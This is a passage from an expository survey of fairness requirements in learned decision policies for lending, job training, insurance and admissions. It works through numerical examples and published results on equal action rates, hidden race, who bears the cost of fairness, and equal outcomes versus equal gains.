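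*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) therefore drops the address and also adjusts the probabilities for income. In a partly simulated test on mortgage applications from Los Angeles, the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for weighting. The three researchers work for a company, Stratyfy. Their test suits their assumption, so errors may be larger in practice. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan and Fisher, 2023) keeps the address and assumes only that surnames don't matter among people of the same race in the same place. This method reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

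Without such an assumption, the data don't determine the gap. In the last row of the table, the auditor sees 73 approvals among the 100 applicants in the rich area and 27 among the 100 in the poor area. The number of approved minority applicants could be from 3 to 30 in the rich area and from 0 to 27 in the poor one. The gap could therefore be anything from 94 points in favour of the majority to 14 points in favour of the minority. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) show how to calculate such ranges in general in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. When they inferred race from county, income or both in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, the ranges were wide and included zero. Sampling error added little to the ranges, so narrowing them would take better proxies rather than more applications of the same kind.

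Chen and colleagues mention one case in which weighting measures the gap correctly. If a policy is blind and the auditor infers race from all the covariates the policy uses, weighting works because people with equal covariates have equal chances whatever their race. This inference requires another dataset that contains both race and those covariates. Otherwise, a careful auditor would report the range along with any single figure and name the assumption behind that figure.

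### Gender, age and older women

A policy can pass a test for gender and a test for age and still fail older women. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants:

| | Younger | Older | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 360 of 600 approved (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60% |
| Women | 496 of 800 approved (62%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 58% |
| All | 61% | 53% | 59% |

The ratio is 0.96 for women compared with men and 0.87 for older compared with younger applicants, so the policy passes the four-fifths test for both sex and age. But the ratio is 0.67 for older women compared with older men, which fails the test. The separate tests miss this because most of the women are young and most of the older applicants are men, so older women have little influence on either average.

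As with gender and race earlier, the auditor has to treat each combination as a separate group, but the groups soon become small. Two genders, five age bands and five ethnic groups make 50 combinations, which would leave an average of 40 people in each. If an auditor tests all 50 at the usual 5% level, two or three will fail by chance on average, even if the policy is fair. A stricter threshold for each test prevents most of these false alarms but misses more real gaps. Auditors can often do better by using the first round of tests to find groups with possible gaps and then testing those groups on new applicants.

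### Whom to count

Equal action rates usually means equal rates among all applicants. Many people would prefer to compare only qualified applicants, such as those who would repay. Kallus and colleagues measure this with the 2016 "equal opportunity" criterion discussed above. The lender can't calculate it directly because it has no repayment data for the applicants it refused.

Counting only borrowers is not enough, but records that include refused applicants may lack repayments. In the data that Coots and colleagues obtained from an online lending platform, one file contained 79,251 loans with their repayments but no refused applicants, and a separate file contained 125,345 applications, including refused ones, but no repayments. Default rates among borrowers are also a poor guide to whether the lender set the same standard for everyone. A lender might approve anyone whose risk of default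 is below 10%. If the approved men mostly have risks of about 2% and the approved women about 8%, the women will default about four times as often, even though the cut-off was the same.

People who never apply are missing from both files. In the record rule example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women want a loan. Suppose the lender announces that it expects a long employment record, and 125 of the 300 men and 500 of the 600 women without one don't apply. The lender then approves 700 of the 875 men and 400 of the 500 women who applied, which is 80% of each group. The lender's file no longer shows a gap, but among everyone who wanted a loan, the approval rate is still 70% for men and 40% for women.

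If the lender then advertises to women and attracts 200 more, of whom it approves 20, the women's approval rate falls from 80% to 60%. More women get loans, but the measured gap in approval rates grows from zero to 20 points. An auditor should look at who applies as well as who succeeds, although estimating how many people wanted to apply requires data from outside the lender.

In hiring, the result also depends on whether one examines each stage or the whole process. If women pass each of four stages at 0.9 times the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it with a ratio of 0.66.

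### When the applicants change

Blindness depends only on the rule, so a policy that ignores gender today will still ignore it next year if nobody changes it. Equal action rates also depend on who applies, because under a blind policy any gap in approval rates between men and women comes from differences in their covariates. The gap can therefore change when those covariates change, even if π stays the same.

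Policies with separate thresholds have the same problem. In the earlier example of ten applicants, the lender approved women earning at least 28,000 and men earning at least 42,000, and so approved three of the five applicants in each group. If every woman's income rises by 4,000 and the men's incomes stay the same, the lender would approve four women and three men under the old thresholds. The quantile adjustment of Bearth and colleagues takes its ranks from the training data, so it can go out of date in the same way. A neural network trained to hide gender may also fail to hide it in new applicants.

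A lender can recalculate the thresholds from recent applications, but first it has to notice the change. With 200 men and 200 women a month, a gap of five points could easily arise by chance, so the lender may need to combine several months of data. If it instead tests every month at the 5% level, even a policy with equal rates has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

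## What does the requirement cost, and who bears the cost?

A fairness requirement rules out some of the policies that an analyst could otherwise choose. The best remaining policy may do as well as the unrestricted policy but can't do better. The cost of the requirement is the difference in policy value:

cost = V(unrestricted policy) − V(best action-fair policy)

This is an average over all applicants, so it doesn't show who loses. One has to compare the group values (the policy values among women and among men) to see that.

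### A loan that helps some and harms others

In Frauen and colleagues' hypothetical student loan example, a loan helps men with high grades and harms everyone else. Half of the men and half of the women have high grades. The unrestricted policy lends only to men with high grades, which gives everyone an outcome of 1.

An action-fair policy, as Frauen and colleagues define it, must give women and men with high grades the same chance of a loan. Lending to all of them lowers each woman's outcome from 1 to −1 and raises each man's from 0 to 1. There are four men for every woman, so the average outcome rises by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The best action-fair policy therefore lends to everyone with high grades.

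| Who gets a loan | Women | Men | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with high grades (unrestricted) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone with high grades (best action-fair policy) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Men with high grades and women with low grades | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| One in three of those with high grades, by lottery | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Frauen and colleagues report group values twice as large, because their derivation adds the outcomes at the two grade levels instead of averaging them. The error doesn't change which policy is best.

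The women bear the entire cost. They get loans as often as men do, but their average outcome falls from 1 to 0 because a blind policy has to make the same choice for all applicants with high grades, and the men's gains outweigh the women's losses. If women made up more than a third of the applicants, their losses would outweigh the men's gains, and the best action-fair policy would lend to nobody. The women's average would then stay at 1, and the men's would fall to 0.5.

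In the third row, the lender only has to equalise the approval rates and may use gender to do so, as Bearth and colleagues' definition allows. It then gives the women's share of the loans to women with low grades, because a loan harms them less. This halves the cost, but the lender would have trouble explaining why it chose those women.

In the last row, the policy must also give women and men equal group values. It makes far fewer loans to do so, and both groups end up worse off than under the unrestricted policy, which already gave them equal values.

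### What the experiments found

Frauen and colleagues also measured the cost in simulated lending data with 3,000 applicants, grouped by two genders. They suggest that the outcome could be the lender's profit. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the true effect of each loan and could work out the best possible policies to compare with those from FairPol, their training method.

| Policy | All | Group 0 | Group 1 |
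|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Best action-fair policy | 1.03 | 0.01 | 1.46 |
| FairPol | 1.01 to 1.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 1.43 to 1.45 |

As with the student loans, one group's value falls sharply while the other's doesn't change. The averages imply that group 1 makes up about 70% of the applicants. The simulation is set up so that a loan to an applicant in the top quarter of credit scores earns 0.3 in group 1 and loses 0.3 in group 0, so a policy that can't distinguish the groups chooses the action that is better for the larger one.

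FairPol comes within about 0.02 of the best action-fair policy, so almost all of the loss in performance comes from the fairness requirement, not the method. A small dataset lowers performance further, and FairPol reached only 0.93 with 1,000 records instead of 3,000.

The sizes of these numbers are uncertain. The paper reports an unfairness score of 2.42 for the unrestricted policy, but it defines the score as an average difference between approval probabilities, which can't exceed 1. A note to the results mentions a factor of ten, so the difference was probably 0.242, and the policy values may also be ten times too large. The paper's outcome formula doesn't reproduce the group values either.

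Who bears the cost also depends on whose outcome Y measures. If Y is the lender's profit, the fall from 0.74 to 0.01 means the lender stops making money on group 0. The people in group 0 may be no worse off, and some may have a loan they wanted. In the student loan example, Y is the applicant's own salary, so the women themselves bear the loss.

For a test on real data, Frauen and colleagues used Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. From the records of 24,646 people, they learned whom to enrol to minimise out-of-pocket medical costs. A higher policy value means lower costs.

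| Policy | Rank correlation with gender | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.101 | 0.165 |
| FairPol | 0.015 | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.160 |

FairPol removed most of the association with gender, and both men and women lost a little. The losses are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so the results don't reliably show that men lost more than women. The losses are probably small because free insurance lowers most people's bills, and even the unrestricted policy recommends it to the majority. The fairness adjustment in the Swiss study caused little loss for a similar reason.

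The Oregon figures also assume that no hidden factor affected both the action and the outcome, which is doubtful. The lottery was random, but the action in this analysis is signing up for Medicaid, which the winners decided for themselves. People who expected large medical bills had more reason to sign up, and the covariates include no measure of health other than earlier emergency visits.

A small average loss can still fall on people who are poorly placed to bear it. In the Swiss study, Bearth and colleagues found that the people affected by the adjustment, whether they lost or gained, were older than those it didn't affect (about 42 versus 36) and had earned much less before losing their jobs.

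### Would every group prefer the unrestricted policy?

One of the proofs by Frauen and colleagues relies on the fact that, if a policy may use gender and nothing limits the number of loans, the analyst can pick the best policy for women and the best policy for men separately. The unrestricted policy combines these two, so no other policy gives either group a higher value.

It follows that action fairness can't raise any group's value above what the unrestricted policy gives it. Whenever the requirement lowers overall value, at least one group loses and none gains, which economists describe by saying that the unrestricted policy Pareto-dominates the fair one. If neither women nor men would vote against the unrestricted policy, it is hard to say on whose behalf the lender should give it up.

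The argument is valid, but it assumes that there are enough loans for everyone who would benefit. In a second example from Frauen and colleagues, with the same four kinds of applicants, a loan raises the outcome by 2 for men with high grades and by 1 for everyone else. If there is enough money, the unrestricted policy lends to everyone, which is action-fair, so requiring action fairness does not lower the average outcome.

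Now suppose the money covers only 40% of the applicants. The unrestricted policy gives every loan to a man with high grades. The best action-fair policy gives each applicant with high grades, man or woman, an 80% chance. The women's average outcome rises by 0.4 and the men's falls by 0.2. The policy value still drops by 0.08 because men are the larger group, but the women have a good reason to want the requirement. Most things that people compete for, such as jobs and university places, are scarce in this way.

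The comparison with the unrestricted policy is also irrelevant for a lender that is not allowed to use gender. Such a lender would start from the best blind policy, which in the first student loan example is to lend to everyone with high grades. That policy leaves women with an average of 0. Women do gain from a further restriction such as the lottery in the last row of the table, which raises their average to 0.67.

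Another reply is that approving a loan doesn't force anyone to take it. If the women with high grades knew that the loan would harm them, they would turn it down, and the action-fair policy would have the same value as the unrestricted one. This reply holds only if people can judge the effect on themselves and are free to refuse. An unemployed person whom a job centre assigns to a course may lose benefits for not attending.

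People may also value access for its own sake. A woman may want to be eligible on the same terms as a man even if she never applies, and she may resent a lender that refuses her for her own good. V(π) leaves this out because Y measures only results. Bearth and colleagues accept that one group may have to give up some policy value for fairness. They contrast this with the approach of Viviano and Bradic, who choose the least unfair of the Pareto-optimal policies. The value of access is a persuasive reason to accept a modest loss, but much less so when, as in the first example, the group that gains access loses everything the unrestricted policy gave it.

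### Equal rates with the wrong people

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) makes an early and influential critique about who gets chosen within each group. It describes an organisation that wants to recruit talented people from two groups. In the minority, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance. In the majority, it is the other way round. The organisation knows only the majority's habits, so it looks for people with a background in finance.

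If half of each group studied finance, this policy invites equal shares of both groups. It is also blind, so it meets even Frauen and colleagues' strict definition. But it picks the stronger half of the majority and the weaker half of the minority.

Dwork and colleagues point out that the mistake comes from ignoring group membership. An organisation that considered it could recruit engineers from one group and finance graduates from the other while keeping the rates equal. The objection therefore applies to requiring blindness and equal rates together. It is weaker against equal rates alone, although they don't prevent the mistake either.

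A decision maker can also deliberately select unqualified members of a group to build a case against selecting from that group later, which Dwork and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prophecy. They mention a milder version in firms whose auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews. The firms meet the number but take less care to invite the best ones. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) adds that equal rates are particularly easy to game in this way.

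We can calculate the harm in the earlier example, where 600 of the 1,000 men and 600 of the 1,000 women would repay a loan. The lender approves the 700 men with a long employment record, of whom 540 would repay, and has to approve 700 women as well.

- If it picks the women at random, 40% of them default, compared with 23% of the men.
- If it takes all the women with a record and half of the others, 31% default.

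After the random selection, women look like much worse borrowers than men in the lender's records, although both groups contain the same number of people who would repay. An analyst who later learns a policy from those records might well conclude that lending to women is a mistake.

A lender that maximises policy value under the requirement has no reason to choose at random, so the objection is mainly to using equal rates as the only test. Dwork and colleagues propose adding another test. Their method matches minority members with majority members who are as similar to them as possible, while using the whole majority evenly, and gives each minority member the same chances as her matches. The rates come out equal and similar people within a group still get similar chances, so the lender can no longer meet the requirement by lending to the minority's weakest applicants.

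Dwork and colleagues also give a reason not to drop equal rates altogether. Suppose 90% of a minority and 10% of the majority have low credit scores. A company shows people with high scores a good loan offer, and people with low scores a hostile message designed to drive them away. It treats people with the same score alike, yet it drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. A rule that requires only that similar individuals be treated alike permits this, but a rule that requires equal rates does not.

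### Groups that differ in risk

Lenders more often object that some groups are in fact less likely to repay. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts a result by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that states this position precisely. The lender does best by approving everyone whose chance of repayment is above a break-even point. That point depends only on how much a default costs and a repaid loan earns, not on how many women or men are above it. A lender that moves its cut-offs to equalise the rates therefore turns down good loans, makes bad ones, or both.

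The earlier lending example gives a sense of the size of the cost. In it, 70% of the men and 40% of the women have a long employment record. The lender earns an average of 100 on a loan to someone with a long record and loses an average of 50 on a loan to anyone else.

| Requirement | Best policy | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approve people with a record | 55 |
| Equal rates | Also approve half of the women without a record | 47.5 |
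| Equal rates and blindness | Approve everyone | 32.5 |

The strict version costs three times as much as equal rates alone, because the lender can't lend to more women without also lending to men who are just as risky.

In this example the lender bears the cost, at least until it raises its interest rates. But applicants can lose out instead if bad loans lose more money. If a loan to someone without a record lost 150, the lender would equalise approval rates by cutting the men's to 40%. It would refuse 300 men with good records, and no additional women would get loans. If the policy also had to be blind, the lender would make no loans at all.

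The best answer to this objection is that the recorded risks may be wrong. *Machine learning fairness notions* recommends equal rates when flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcome unreliable, but warns that equal rates mislead when the groups' true outcome rates differ. Suppose staff recorded women's late payments as defaults, and loans to women without a record actually earned 10 instead of losing 50. Equal rates would then raise the lender's profit from 55 to 56.5 per applicant, even though its records would imply a fall of 7.5.

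That is an argument for the requirement, but it is also an argument for correcting the records. A lender with accurate records would approve all 600 women without an employment record and earn 58. Equal rates correct for bad measurement only roughly, because the size of the correction doesn't depend on the size of the error. They make the most sense where people have good reason to suspect the records are wrong but cannot correct them.

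Another answer is that even if the risks are real, it matters where they came from. If the women's weaker records come from dismissals for pregnancy, refusing them loans adds to the injustice. Dwork and colleagues describe a related idea behind affirmative action, which is that the usual measures may miss potential that people couldn't develop because they had less access to resources. It may then be fairer to compare the strongest members of a disadvantaged group with the strongest members of the other group than with people who have the same scores. Bearth and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they adjust by ranks.

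This justifies helping the women, but it doesn't settle who should pay. The lender didn't dismiss anyone, and neither did its other customers. A government that runs a loan scheme can reasonably spend public money to repair an injustice. It is less obvious that a small bank should bear the cost, although one could say the same of many of businesses' legal duties.

### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

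So far, approval has counted as good for the applicant unless Y said otherwise. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, question this for lending. A borrower who repays gets a better credit score, while one who defaults gets a worse one and will find it harder to borrow again. In their simplest model, the expected change in the score of a borrower who repays with probability ρ is

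Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the change after a default. The change in a group's average score is the sum of these changes over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. A loan then raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above 67%. The bank earns 0.2 on a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default, so it needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. Among the women who apply, 20% have a 90% chance of repaying, 30% have a 75% chance and 50% have a 50% chance. The bank approves the women most likely to repay first.

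| Share of women approved | Change in women's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +7 |
| 50% | +10.75 |
| 80% | +3.25 |
| 100% | −1.75 |

If the bank has to match a 50% approval rate among men, the women benefit. If it has to match 80%, the women's average score still rises, but by less than it would have without the requirement. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. At 100%, the women's average score falls, which they call active harm.

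They prove that equal approval rates can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never causes a decline. The example satisfies this assumption because the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrowers'. In some cases, equal approval rates cause a decline while the "equal opportunity" criterion of 2016, which equalises approval rates among people who would repay, does not. Their experiments with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

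Liu and colleagues also point out that the requirement does harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how well a disadvantaged group repays. Suppose the women in the example whom the bank gives a 50% chance of repaying really have a 70% chance. Each loan to them then adds 5 points on average, and approving everyone raises the women's average score by 13.25 points, more than any other policy in the table.

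They also model a refusal as harmless, though they acknowledge that a wrongful refusal could reduce a person's later chances and that the model could include this effect. If a student has to give up her degree because she can't get a loan, the refusal may well harm her more than a damaged credit score would. A credit score is also a narrow measure of how someone's life is going.

Equal rates are, however, an indirect way to improve the group's position. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the improvement directly, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would approve the best 50% of women, whatever the rate among men. It would lose a little money on the women with a 75% chance of repaying and would not lend to those whom a loan is likely to hurt. But this approach requires quite accurate knowledge of the loans' effects.

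Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a fairer policy can also benefit the lender once its decisions have changed the applicants. For example, lending to a woman with a 79% chance of repaying loses the bank 0.01 on average, so a bank that considers only the present loan refuses her. But if repaying raises her chance to 87% the next time she applies, the second loan is worth 0.07 to the bank. If she defaults on the first loan, the bank needn't give her another. The first loan therefore brings in about 0.055 later on average (0.79 × 0.07), several times the 0.01 it loses.

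They prove a general version for a lender that can give more or less weight to fairness when choosing a policy. The result holds if lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves her, on average, in a better state for the lender than refusing her would. Giving fairness little or no weight is then a mistake, because some fairer policy is at least as good for both sides in the changed population and better for one. In their experiments with credit scores of white and Black Americans, small weights on fairness were inferior in this sense when the lender counted only the loans it made.

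Several conditions limit how much this helps action fairness. The basic result uses a standard that depends only on the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's approval rate. Equal approval rates can require the lender to refuse more men, so the gain on women must also exceed the loss on men. The women must also not overtake the men, or a new gap opens in the other direction. The policies use a separate cut-off for each group, so they aren't blind.

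The comparison also counts only the later round of loans. It leaves out the first loss, which is close to zero for applicants just below the break-even point but grows the further below that point the lender goes. A benefit to the lender also doesn't prove a benefit to the borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a decision maker who wants to classify applicants correctly can gain from defaults, because people who have defaulted are easier to reject with confidence. The interests of lender and borrowers coincide most clearly for applicants between the borrowers' break-even point and the bank's, here between 67% and 80%. An equal-rates rule that approves applicants far below that range causes the harm that Liu and colleagues describe.

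### When equal actions make sense

Bearth and colleagues stress the direction of the action's effect, which is the best guide to who loses from the requirement. When the action helps every group and there is enough for everyone, no group loses anything. When there isn't enough, the requirement moves benefits from one group to another. Whether that is fair is debatable, but the action doesn't harm the people who receive it.

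Action fairness is a poor criterion when the action helps one group and harms another. Suppose a job centre has 60 places on a course in the local language. The course adds three months of employment for each foreigner and takes two months from each native speaker, who can't work while attending. Giving all the places to foreigners adds 180 months of employment in total, while splitting them equally between the two groups adds 30.

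The job centre can avoid this without abandoning fairness by treating knowledge of the language as a relevant characteristic and requiring equal rates only among people who don't speak it. Foreigners who already speak the language would then stay out of the course too, whereas a rule based on nationality would wrongly include them.

Effects can differ within a group. In the student loan example, the loan has no effect on men on average because it helps those with high grades as much as it harms those with low grades. An analyst should therefore compare the effects on women and men with the same covariates, not only the average effect in each group. If those effects have opposite signs, a blind policy has to harm one or withhold a benefit from the other.

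Frauen and colleagues write that action fairness typically suits cases when a refusal does no immediate harm and when the task is to select some people from a large pool, as in hiring. They recommend a different standard for emergency services, where the aim is to make the worst outcome as good as possible. If ambulances reach one district much more slowly than another, sending them to both equally often does little for the people who wait longest.

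## Can equal actions be combined with equal outcomes?

Equal actions can have unequal outcomes, as the ambulance example shows. Frauen and colleagues therefore define two forms of value fairness, which compare the group values V(women) and V(men).

A policy is envy-free if the group values differ by no more than a margin α, which the decision maker chooses:

|V(women) − V(men)| ≤ α

A policy is max-min fair if it gives the worse-off group the highest value that any permitted policy could give it. In other words, it maximises

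min{V(women), V(men)}

In economics, an allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have what someone else received. The definition here compares only group averages, so many women may still have reason to envy individual men.

Equal actions and equal outcomes can conflict when an action helps everyone but helps one group more. In an example from Frauen and colleagues, a loan raises every woman's outcome from −1 to 0. It raises a man's outcome from 0 to 1 if his grades are low and to 2 if they are high. Half of each group have high grades.

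| Who gets a loan | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Everyone with low grades | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All women and no men | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lending to everyone is max-min fair. If the policy must be blind and the margin is 1, the lender has to refuse everyone with high grades, which makes both women and men worse off. No blind policy can bring the gap below 1. A lender that may use gender can close the gap by refusing all the men, but this doesn't help the women. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a serious objection to treating equal outcomes as a goal in itself.

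Max-min fairness allows levelling down but never requires it. Lending only to women is also max-min fair, because the worse-off group has a value of 0 either way. A decision maker who adopts the standard should therefore choose the max-min policy with the highest overall value.

### When max-min fairness changes nothing

If a policy may use gender and loans aren't scarce, the analyst can optimise for women and men separately, so the unrestricted policy already gives each group its highest possible value. Frauen and colleagues prove that this policy is therefore also max-min fair.

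When loans are scarce, the two policies can differ. Suppose women make up 20% of the applicants in the example and the money covers only 40% of all applicants. The unrestricted policy lends only to men with high grades, so the women's value stays at −1 and the men's is 1. A max-min policy lends to all the women first, which raises their value to 0 and lowers the men's to 0.5.

Max-min fairness also makes a difference if the policy must be action-fair, because a single rule then has to serve both groups. In the simulated lending data, Frauen and colleagues added each form of value fairness to FairPol, their method for training action-fair policies. These are the results with the direct method of estimation:

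| Policy | All | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness only | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| Action fairness and a penalty on the gap | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Action fairness and max-min | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The max-min policy is much better for group 0 than action fairness alone, but group 0 did just as well under the unrestricted policy, which also gave group 1 twice as much. The results with the gap penalty are less certain, since group 0 got only 0.32 to 0.34 with the other two estimation methods.

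Results on the Medicaid data were weaker. Adding max-min fairness raised the value for men, the worse-off group, from 0.093 to 0.100, an increase smaller than the variation between repeated runs. It also raised the policy's rank correlation with gender from 0.015 to 0.057. A likely reason is that FairPol never hides gender perfectly, and training that rewards better outcomes for one group pushes the policy to use whatever traces of gender remain.

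### When a blind policy can equalise outcomes

Equal group averages can hide large differences between similar people. Bian and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, under which women and men with the same covariates must have the same expected outcome. They prove exactly when a blind policy can meet this standard.

Take people with the same covariates x. Let d₁ be the men's expected outcome minus the women's if everyone receives the action, and d₀ the same difference if nobody does. A blind policy gives all of them the same chance π of the action, so the difference in their expected outcomes is

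π·d₁ + (1 − π)·d₀

Setting this to zero and solving for π gives

π = d₀ / (d₀ − d₁)

This is a valid probability only if d₁ and d₀ have opposite signs or one of them is zero. If men do better both with and without the action, they also do better under every mixture of the two.

Suppose a job centre is considering a course for women and men with the same covariates, and the outcome is months of employment:

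| | With the course | Without the course |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 4 |
| Men | 7 | 3 |

Here d₁ is 2 and d₀ is −1, so π is 1/3. If one in three people attends, the expected outcome is 4.33 months for both women and men. The gaps are the same for students with high grades in the earlier student loan example, where the lottery also approved one in three.

The two requirements together determine π for every combination of covariates, so π can't be chosen to increase the policy value. The only exception is where both gaps are zero, because any probability then gives equal outcomes. In the example, the course helps everyone, and sending everyone would give women 5 months and men 7. Both groups do worse than this under the policy that meets both requirements.

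The condition also has to hold for every combination of covariates, which is unlikely in many of the cases people worry about. If employers pay women less than equally qualified men, women will probably earn less both with and without a student loan. The two gaps then have the same sign, so no blind policy can equalise the outcomes.

A policy that may use gender can produce more combinations of outcomes for the two groups. The job centre can give women any average between 4 and 5 months and men any average between 3 and 7. These ranges overlap, so equal outcomes are possible. For example, sending all the women and half of the men gives both groups an average of 5 months.

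More actions help too. With three courses to choose from, a blind policy still has only one equation to satisfy for each combination of covariates, but more than one probability to set. The job centre may then have several ways to equalise the outcomes, and can choose the one with the highest value.

### Equal outcomes or equal gains

Much of the difficulty in combining equal actions with equal outcomes comes from comparing levels of outcome, which depend on many things besides the action. Suppose women earn 2,000 a month without a loan and men earn 2,400, and a loan adds 200 for everyone. Lending to everyone treats women and men alike and benefits them equally, but it leaves a monthly income gap of 400 that no blind loan policy can remove.

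Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Fairness*, start from what the available actions can change. They write the expected outcome as

f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x)

The term f is the part that no action affects, such as the 400 in the example. The term h is the part of the action's effect that doesn't depend on gender, and g is the part that does. One of the two proposals is to keep the average of g nearly equal across groups and leave f alone. This reduces the gap only as far as the decision maker's actions allow.

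Their other proposal requires the gains from a new policy, compared with the existing one, to be distributed in the same way within each group. They consider this suitable where the existing differences are legitimate, or where the decision maker can't do much about them and wants to avoid making them worse. An example is an update to a health app that younger people are likely to find easier to use.

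Equal gains are much easier to combine with equal actions than equal outcome levels are, but they leave an unjust gap unchanged. They would not satisfy a government that lends to students to narrow the pay gap. Because gains are measured from the starting point, requiring them to be equal can also protect an advantage that an earlier discriminatory policy created. Equal gains are most defensible when the decision maker did not cause the gap and has few means of reducing it.

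### Two attempts at a compromise

Since full equality of actions and outcomes is often impossible, Bian and colleagues look for a compromise. They measure action unfairness by comparing the chances that a policy gives a man and a woman with the same covariates, squaring the difference and averaging over everyone. If the policy makes no random choices, this average is the share of people who would get a different decision if their file listed the other gender. They measure outcome unfairness the same way, using expected outcomes instead of chances.

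Their method first discards any policy if another is fairer in one respect and at least as fair in the other. It then picks the remaining policy with the highest policy value. They tested it on two datasets, and the table also gives their results for policies designed for only one kind of fairness.

| Data and policy | Policy value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance: unrestricted | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
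| Insurance: action fairness only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Insurance: outcome fairness only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Insurance: compromise | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Training: unrestricted | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Training: action fairness only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Training: outcome fairness only | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Training: compromise | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The insurance data cover 18,276 Belgian motor policies, 28% of them held by women. The action is to classify a driver as high-risk or low-risk. The insurer's outcome is the premium minus the claims, and the customer's outcome is the negative of that. Compared with the unrestricted decision policy, the compromise removes about 90% of the action unfairness and more than 80% of the outcome unfairness, but it lowers the policy value by 0.78.

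Most of that fall seems to come from action fairness. Another method in the same comparison had no measurable action unfairness and almost the same value as the compromise (−10.17). Reducing outcome unfairness as well therefore lowered the value to the insurer very little.

These results are a poor guide to real insurance, however. The dataset contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them from the coverage plan, the rate of claims and gender, with 20 added for one sex. A real insurer would charge high-risk drivers more, but this formula doesn't include the risk class, so any effect of the classification on profit must come from differences between the drivers in the two classes.

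The other dataset covers 335 North American undergraduates who were finalists for an entrepreneurship programme. The action is admission, and the outcome is whether the student worked in a start-up afterwards. Without a limit on places, the best policy admitted everyone, which satisfies action fairness without any adjustment. Bian and colleagues therefore capped admissions at 179, the number of students admitted in the data.

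With the cap, the unrestricted policy was very sensitive to gender. An outcome unfairness of 0.12 means that women and men with the same covariates typically differed by about 35 percentage points in their chance of working in a start-up. The compromise reduced the typical difference to about 24 points and hardly lowered the value.

Action fairness alone did better than the compromise on both measures of fairness, so by the method's definition the compromise should not have qualified. It probably qualified because the method tolerates some error in its estimates of unfairness. With the setting that Bian and colleagues used for the insurance data, the tolerance for 335 people would be about 0.26, larger than any difference in fairness between these two policies. In this study, the method therefore traded some fairness for a higher value.

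### Ruling out policies that are worse for everyone

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, put the groups' welfare before fairness. They first discard every policy that the decision maker could improve for one group without making the other worse off. From the remaining policies, they choose the least unfair by whatever measure the decision maker prefers.

They use an example to explain why the order matters. If unfairness means the difference between two groups' gains from a programme, giving the programme to nobody is perfectly fair, because both groups gain nothing. Their method excludes this policy, since using the empty places would help at least one group and harm neither. In the job centre example, they would reject the one-in-three lottery for the same reason. They would send everyone on the course and accept that men end up with two more months of employment than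 women.

They tested the method on the same entrepreneurship data, with at most 150 places. The table gives the estimated share of each group that would work in a start-up, for one of the two covariate sets.

| Admission rule | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average, may use gender | 0.376 | 0.272 |
| Highest average, blind | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Blind, and women must gain at least as much as men | 0.331 | 0.265 |
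| Their method, with the smallest gap in admission rates | 0.433 | 0.208 |

The third row's rule treats students with the same covariates alike and guarantees women at least as large a gain as men. But both women and men do worse under it than under the first row's rule, which has no fairness requirement.

Blindness alone lowered the average, weighted by group size, from about 0.300 to 0.286, a loss of only 5%. In the study by Bian and colleagues, the policy with action fairness alone had a value a third lower than that of the unrestricted policy. The two studies used different covariates and numbers of places, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but the larger loss probably reflects a poor choice among the blind policies.

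Viviano and Bradic describe their principle as "first do no harm", which slightly overstates it. The principle ensures only that no alternative would have been better for one group without hurting the other. For example, the men's share is almost a quarter lower under the last rule in the table than under the first. The estimates are uncertain, because only 89 of the 335 students were women.

This approach is convincing for a training or health programme, where the outcome is the participants' welfare. A policy is hard to defend to women if another would have been better for them and no worse for men. The argument is weaker if the outcome is a lender's profit, because a more profitable policy may not be better for borrowers.

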